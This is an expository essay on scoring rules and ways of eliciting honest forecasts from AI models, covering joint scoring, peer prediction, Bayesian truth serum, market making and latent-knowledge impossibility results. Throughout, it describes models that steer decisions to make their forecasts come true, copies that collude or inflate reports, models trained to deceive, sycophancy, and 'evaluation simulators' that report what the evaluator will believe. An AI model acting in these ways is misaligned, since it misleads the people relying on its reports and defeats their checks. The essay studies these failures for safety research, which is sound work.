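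When a forecast can influence the outcome, the Brier score rewards forecasters for pushing the outcome's probability toward 0 or 1, because that makes the outcome easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Oesterheld and colleagues that proper scoring rules generally give forecasters this incentive. They also found that the best-scoring forecast usually doesn't match the outcome's probability once the forecast has been made.

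In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, any forecast above 70% brings extra care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%, so no forecast can be right. An honest system that kept correcting its forecasts to match the results would swing back and forth across the threshold, and its revisions would be easy to predict.

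The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected Brier score is 0.13. Any forecast above 70% would save most of them but score worse than 0.41.

### When a forecast decides what anyone observes

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, the risk with extra care and the risk without. Honest answers of 20% and 90% would lead it to give the care, and the expected Brier score would be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. But the forecaster could claim that the risk with extra care is 95%. The hospital would then withhold the care, so nobody would find out that the 95% was false, and the honest forecast of 90% would get a better expected score of 0.09.

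Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If a decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make honesty the best policy for a single forecaster. Calibration tests can't detect the false forecast, because it concerns an option that nobody tries.

Hudson describes two earlier remedies. In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that the decision-maker can get honest answers by giving every option some chance of being chosen. For example, the hospital could withhold the care from 5% of patients at random and multiply the scores of the forecasts for those patients by 20. The forecaster could no longer improve its expected score by influencing the choice, but the hospital would have to let some patients die unnecessarily.

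Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) instead let the expert choose the option and receive a payment proportional to how good the result is. The decision-maker then has to put a value on every possible result, which is often difficult, and may not learn the probabilities.

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and relying on the most favourable forecast for each of the hospital's options. Each forecaster's reward is its score minus the average score of the others. Influencing the choice no longer helps a forecaster, because an easier question raises everyone's score equally.

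Suppose one forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care, and the other falsely reports 95%. The hospital believes the honest forecaster and gives the care. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar loses the difference, 0.56. If the liar instead claimed that the risk without extra care was 10%, the hospital would withhold the care, and the liar would lose 0.64. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best option, and that only competitive scoring of this kind can guarantee this.

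The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Two copies of a model that both want an early release would still have a reason to inflate their forecasts. If each gains k per unit of its own reported probability, subtracting the other's score doesn't affect that incentive, and both inflate by k/(2w).

### What a rule rewards and what a model learns

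These results concern reporters that try to maximize their expected score. Training a model on Brier scores rewards honest forecasts, but the model may instead learn another habit that scored well in training, such as repeating what human forecasters usually say. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* compares people's point-chasing to the problem of *inner alignment*, in which a trained system pursues something other than what its designers intended.

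A model trained only on old questions gets no reward for changing their outcomes, which have already happened. Hudson lists several ways it might still come to influence outcomes. It might search for the report with the best expected score, or carry over what it learned from old questions to new ones that it can influence. Competition between developers might also favour models that make self-fulfilling forecasts.

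Hudson tested joint scoring on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, because they learned to steer the decision-maker toward actions with predictable outcomes. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With joint scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

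In a second experiment, joint scoring with two slightly different predictions from the same network also removed steering that the network had already learned, and did so faster than taking away the incentive. However, Hudson deliberately trained the networks on how their forecasts affected the decision, so the experiments don't show that ordinary forecasting models learn to steer.

Small distortions also have little effect on the score. Suppose a model reports 50% on questions where the right figure is 40%. Its Brier score is worse by only 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.10. An evaluator comparing its score with an honest model's would need about 750 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator would need only about 190 for the same chance of detecting the distortion by comparing the model's average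 report with how often the events happened.

A developer may also stop scoring a model once people are using it. In the inflation formula, w is then the weight on accuracy that remains from training, and the evaluator can't change it by announcing a larger penalty. If the model therefore reports 50% under announced penalties of both w = 1 and w = 2, the evaluator's calculation gives a credence of 50%, however much the model has inflated its reports.

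## What can be done when no outcome will settle the question?

Some questions won't resolve for decades, such as whether today's AI systems will have made life better by 2100. Others never will, such as whether a cancelled system would have been safe to release. Proper scoring rules can't be used without an outcome, and a model can pass every consistency check if its false reports are consistent with one another. The evaluator can still examine the reports for drift, but rewarding a model for showing no drift would give a perfect score to one that answered 50% every week.

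The evaluator needs something to compare the reports with. Researchers have proposed using other reporters' answers, a later forecast, or the verdict a person would reach after hearing all the arguments.

### Paying one reporter for predicting another

Under *peer prediction*, devised by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a reporter's pay depends on how well its report predicts someone else's. Suppose two AI models separately review the cancelled system's safety plan, which is equally likely to be sound or weak. Each model approves of a sound plan 85% of the time and a weak one 45% of the time. (Miller and colleagues use these numbers in an example about product ratings.)

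A model that disapproves of the plan should still assign a 54% probability to the other model approving. If the evaluator rewarded the models for agreeing with each other, the disapproving model would do better by reporting approval.

Peer prediction instead turns each model's verdict into a forecast of another model's verdict. If a model reports approval, the evaluator calculates a 71% chance that the other model will approve too, compared with 54% if it reports disapproval. The evaluator scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score. If the other model is honest, a model that disapproves has an expected penalty of 0.69 for reporting disapproval and 0.75 for claiming to approve. The evaluator has to know all the probabilities to use this method, although the model only has to give its verdict.

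Honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both models always report approval, each receives a penalty of 0.34, and a model that switched to disapproval alone would receive 0.62. The average penalty for honest reporting is 0.63, so both do much better by ignoring the plan and always approving. Always reporting disapproval is also an equilibrium, with a penalty of 0.77. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as truth-telling. Two copies of one model might well settle on the same uninformative answer without communicating.

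### Answers that are surprisingly common

An evaluator often won't know the probabilities that peer prediction requires. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets around this by asking each respondent for an answer and a forecast of how the others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

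score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / average share predicted for it)

The average here is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate forecasts of the group's answers.

The method works because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Suppose a large number of models review the safety plan. Those that approve predict 71% approval, and those that disapprove predict 54%. If they all report honestly, the scores for their answers are:

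| Plan | Share that approves | Score for "approve" | Score for "disapprove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85% | +0.22 | −0.73 |
| Weak | 45% | −0.30 | +0.38 |

A model that disapproves assigns a 79% probability to the plan being weak. Based on that probability, its expected score is +0.15 for saying "disapprove" and −0.19 for saying "approve". The honest answer has the higher expected score even though the model predicts that most of the others will disagree with it.

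This calculation assumes that the models begin with the same prior and that, for a plan of a given quality, their verdicts are independent. The second assumption fits language models badly because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose each of four models is wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on about one question in 600. If half of each model's errors came from misconceptions they all shared, all four would be wrong on at least one question in ten. On yes-or-no questions they would all give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

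Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* describes a 2026 test in which four language models judged 871 code review items. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, but reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes both results to the method making the panel's confidence less extreme, and says shared training data broke the independence assumption. The better calibration is useful, but it doesn't show that any model reported more honestly.

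### Training models without correct answers

Peer prediction has had more success against deliberate falsehoods. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model, the "expert", to estimate how likely one model's answer is, before and after it sees another model's answer. The second model earns

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer)

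If its answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 20%, it earns ln 2, or 0.69.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter judge to rate the answers directly.

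Detection improved as the expert became weaker relative to the models it was judging. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer has to rely on testimony, so false testimony harms the juror's predictions more and earns a lower score.

The method can fail if too many of the models lie. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. The method was more resistant to this with a much smaller expert. The correlation across topics between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Many questions that never resolve have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics, so I would not rely on these scores for them without further tests.

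The truth serum can also serve as a training reward. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, asked a small model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. They sampled 64 answers to each question and scored them against one another. The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the four other models they trained hardly changed on this test under the ordinary prompt.

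This reward can reduce flattery if some of the 64 answers are honest. If all 64 repeat the user's view and confidently predict that the others will too, every answer scores zero and the model learns nothing. A model that always misreports in the same way could therefore go uncorrected. In theory, a group in which every answer is reversed also earns as much as a truthful one.

The theory behind the truth serum doesn't fully explain the experiment either. Mytsyk and colleagues found that rewarding only the forecasts of the group's answers reduced flattery nearly as much as the full reward did, although that part of the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is honest. The training seems to have worked on this model, but perhaps not for the reason given in the theory.

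### A later report in place of an outcome

Another possible substitute for the outcome, based on the martingale condition, is a later, better-informed report. The evaluator would penalise today's report by its squared distance from the later one. If the reporter expects the later report to equal its own credence on average and can't influence it, the reporter does best by stating that credence, as under the Brier score. The later report must come from someone else, because a reporter could avoid any penalty by repeating its first report.

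*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies this idea to a sequence of reporters who each see all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. Most reporters then receive a reward for improving on the report before theirs, with the final report used in place of the true outcome. The last few receive a flat fee.

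The final reporter might believe an earlier lie, however. Suppose everyone starts at 90% and each reporter has a private clue that is right 60% of the time. A favourable clue raises the credence to 93.1%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 85.7%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a reporter with a favourable clue expects to score 0.006 by reporting it truthfully, but 0.009 by pretending it was unfavourable if only one more reporter follows. Lying scores higher because it moves the credence further from 90% and the next reporter will largely accept it.

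If the final reporter had enough other evidence to know the truth, the same lie would lose about 0.021. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore base a reporter's pay on results only if the reporter is far enough from the end. They prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium if the reporters are rational, share a prior and have clues that are independent given the truth. If everyone ignores their clues and repeats the same number, they all earn nothing.

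*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the experimental record of methods that work without outcomes as mixed. It is more sceptical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out at their own final price, which it calls bubbles. It describes one market that correctly predicted the results of 75% of attempts to replicate scientific studies and eventually paid out at its final price because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the actual results, so their accuracy is not evidence for the method.

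### Training a prediction that no argument can move

Hubinger's 2020 post *AI safety via market making* uses a person's final judgement in place of the outcome. One model, M, predicts what probability the person will give after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that would move M's prediction as far as possible. M then predicts again, and the process repeats until its predictions stop changing. Training compares each of M's predictions with the person's final judgement.

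Suppose M begins at 40%. The adversary's best argument raises the prediction to 60%, and a rebuttal lowers it to 55%, where it stays. If the person also ends at 55%, M should have said 55% at the start. Over many questions, M learns to take account of arguments before the adversary makes them. Earlier sections used the absence of foreseeable movement as a test of honesty, and here it becomes a goal of training. After training, the developer keeps M and discards the adversary.

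Both models must optimise only for the current step. An adversary that maximised its reward over the whole exchange might reveal its information in small pieces, producing the same kind of steady climb as a persuader who leads a listener to a target. M must also predict the person's judgement without trying to influence it, or it might steer the person toward a verdict that is easy to predict.

Even if all this works, a stable prediction can be false. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but a misleading argument brings the person down to 30% and no rebuttal brings them back. M will learn to predict 30% from the start, so its prediction will never drift. Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. His main remedy is to let the adversary use a later argument to question the version of itself that made an earlier one. The adversary would be rewarded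 for exposing a lie, because doing so would move the prediction back. This helps only if the questioning can uncover the lie and the person accepts the correction.

The person may also have time for only a few arguments. Suppose 60 of 100 coins landed heads, but the person can look at only ten, which the adversary chooses. If the person assumes half of the unseen coins are heads, they will estimate 55 after seeing ten heads and 45 after seeing ten tails. M might learn to predict 55 or 45 even when it has the correct answer, 60.

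In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version without a human judge or training. One copy of a model answered a question and gave a probability, another copy argued against it, and the first could then revise its answer. They ran this with 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

The final answers were more accurate than the first ones in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The Qwen models improved by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the questions. The average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7 for the GPT models, and from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 5 for the Llama models. The comparison was with the model's first answer, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

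The experiment also defined stability loosely. It stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 20 points of one another. A model that went from 40% to 50% to 60% would count as settled, even if its next estimate was predictably 70%. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies argued in good faith, so we can't tell from their results whether persuasive falsehoods would survive.

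### When does rewarding truth also reward honesty?

In market making, M learns to predict a person's verdict, which may differ from what M would conclude. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar gap can arise whenever a model learns from an evaluator's feedback.

A fact is *latent* if the evaluator can't observe it directly. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most likely. For example, a football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can make an honest call that is not truthful. *Eliciting latent knowledge* means training a capable model that answers honestly, including about latent facts.

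If the evaluator always knows the right answer and rewards it, the model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty, even when the model's answer is wrong. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough model with enough information to identify the right answer is honest exactly when it is truthful.

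Even if the evaluator occasionally makes random mistakes, a model can still have the best chance of a reward by giving the answer it thinks is more likely. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer is yes, and the evaluator marks a random 10% of answers wrongly. The model has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% chance of a reward for "yes" and a 34% chance for "no", so it should still say yes.

Friedl and colleagues consider only single answers like this, and stated probabilities are more sensitive to faulty marks. If the evaluator used the Brier score with the same faulty marks, a model with a credence of 70% would do best by reporting 66%. In general, it would report 0.1 + 0.8c, where c is its credence. Because this distortion is linear, it would leave no predictable drift before resolution.

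Mistakes that a model can predict are worse. Suppose a human engineer labels code as correct or faulty but always misses a certain kind of subtle bug. A model that detects such a bug will get more reward by calling the code correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that gets the maximum reward in all the situations covered will be an *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives the answer the evaluator will believe.

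The main impossibility result concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but will make some in other situations. An honest model and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only later, when the engineer meets code too difficult to check. A training method that selects models only by reward may therefore produce either one.

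The theorem shows that such training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. It also assumes that the model and the evaluator describe the world using the same variables, so that each question has a clear meaning for both. The theorem would not cover a method that could distinguish the two models by examining their internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such evidence as feedback.

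Penalizing drift would not be enough to escape the result. A simulator might believe there is an 80% chance that the evaluator will judge a system safe, but only a 40% chance that the system is safe. If it reports 80% as the probability that the system is safe and updates that number coherently as evidence arrives, its reports will form a martingale, just as an honest model's would. Peer prediction could also fail, because two simulators trained on the same evaluator would predict each other's answers very well.
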